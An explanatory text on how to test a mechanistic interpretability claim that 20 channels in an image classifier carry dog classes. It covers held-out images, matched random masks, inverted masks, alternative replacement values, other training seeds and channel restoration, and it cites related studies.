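Suppose a researcher has studied two late layers of a classifier and says that "these 20 channels carry the dog classes". Six of the channels are in one layer and 14 in the other. "Carry" is vague, so the first step is to write down what the claim predicts. In this frozen network, recognising dogs should depend on these channels, other classes should depend on them much less, and their activations should contain information about the dog in the picture. Each of the following checks tests a different way in which the claim could be wrong:

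| Check | Wrong explanation it excludes | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | The channels looked important by luck on the images used to choose them | On new images, dogs lose hardly any accuracy |
| Random masks matched by layer | Removing any six and 14 channels from these layers does the same harm | Many random masks hurt dogs as much |
| Inverted mask | The 20 channels are just one of several groups that can do the job | The network still recognises dogs without them |
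| Another replacement value | Zero disturbed a constant signal that has nothing to do with dogs | Activations from pictures without dogs do little harm |
| Other training seeds | The grouping is an accident of one training run | Other networks have no comparable group (this refutes only a general claim) |
| Putting channels back | The network was so damaged that restoring any channels would help | Random channels restore dog recognition equally well |

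The held-out photographs should include dogs indoors, lawns without dogs, and wolves, foxes and cats. If wolves and foxes lose as much accuracy as dogs, the channels may detect muzzles or fur, and "dog" is the wrong label. Calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because the game fails without it is the same mistake.

About a thousand random masks are enough for comparison with the real one. If none of 999 random masks hurts dog recognition as much as the real mask, the chance of such an extreme result from a random choice is about 1 in 1,000. The comparison should use the loss on dogs minus the loss on other classes, because a mask that ruins the whole network also ruins dog recognition. Removing channels with strong activations disturbs the network more, so it helps to repeat the test with random channels of similar average activation.

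Csordás and colleagues used inverted masks to separate what is necessary from what is sufficient. Here the researcher runs the network once with only the 20 channels active in these two layers, and once with only the other channels active. If the network fails in both runs, the 20 channels are necessary but need help from others, and "carry" is too strong. The first run must include pictures without dogs, in case the network now outputs "dog" for every picture. The researcher should also count the channels in later layers that were inactive before and became active in this run, since they may be compensating for the removed channels.

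Yavuz shows why held-out tests and random controls are not enough without also trying a replacement value other than zero. In a small language model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers had no effect, and zeroing the chosen ones also reduced the lead on new questions. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with their values from other questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly constant. The model depended on the neurons' output, but there was no evidence that this output carried information about the particular city.

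Replacing the dog channels' activations with those from another picture of the same breed should do little harm to dog recognition, while using those from a picture of a lorry should do a lot. Swapping activations between breeds can show more precisely what the channels carry. If the classifier labels a beagle picture "poodle" when the 20 channels hold a poodle's activations, the channels help to tell breeds apart. If the label stays "beagle" but the lorry's activations destroy dog recognition, the channels probably carry only the information that a dog is present.

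The order of channels is arbitrary in networks trained from different seeds, so the researcher has to repeat the whole selection in, say, ten networks and compare how large the groups are, what they respond to and how much harm removing them does. Failing to find similar groups in the other nine would not refute the claim about the first network.

The researcher removes half the channels in both layers, including the 20, then restores either the 20 or a random set of removed channels, six from one layer and 14 from the other. Restoring the 20 should improve accuracy on dogs much more than on other classes, without making the network label other animals as dogs. Zhang's restoration test applied the same logic to weights.

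In a further test, based on Fakhar and Hilgetag's network, the researcher keeps the 20 channels out and removes each remaining channel in turn. If one of these removals makes the classifier recognise dogs again, the 20 channels may have been suppressing a competing channel, such as one that pushes the answer towards "wolf", instead of supplying the evidence for "dog".
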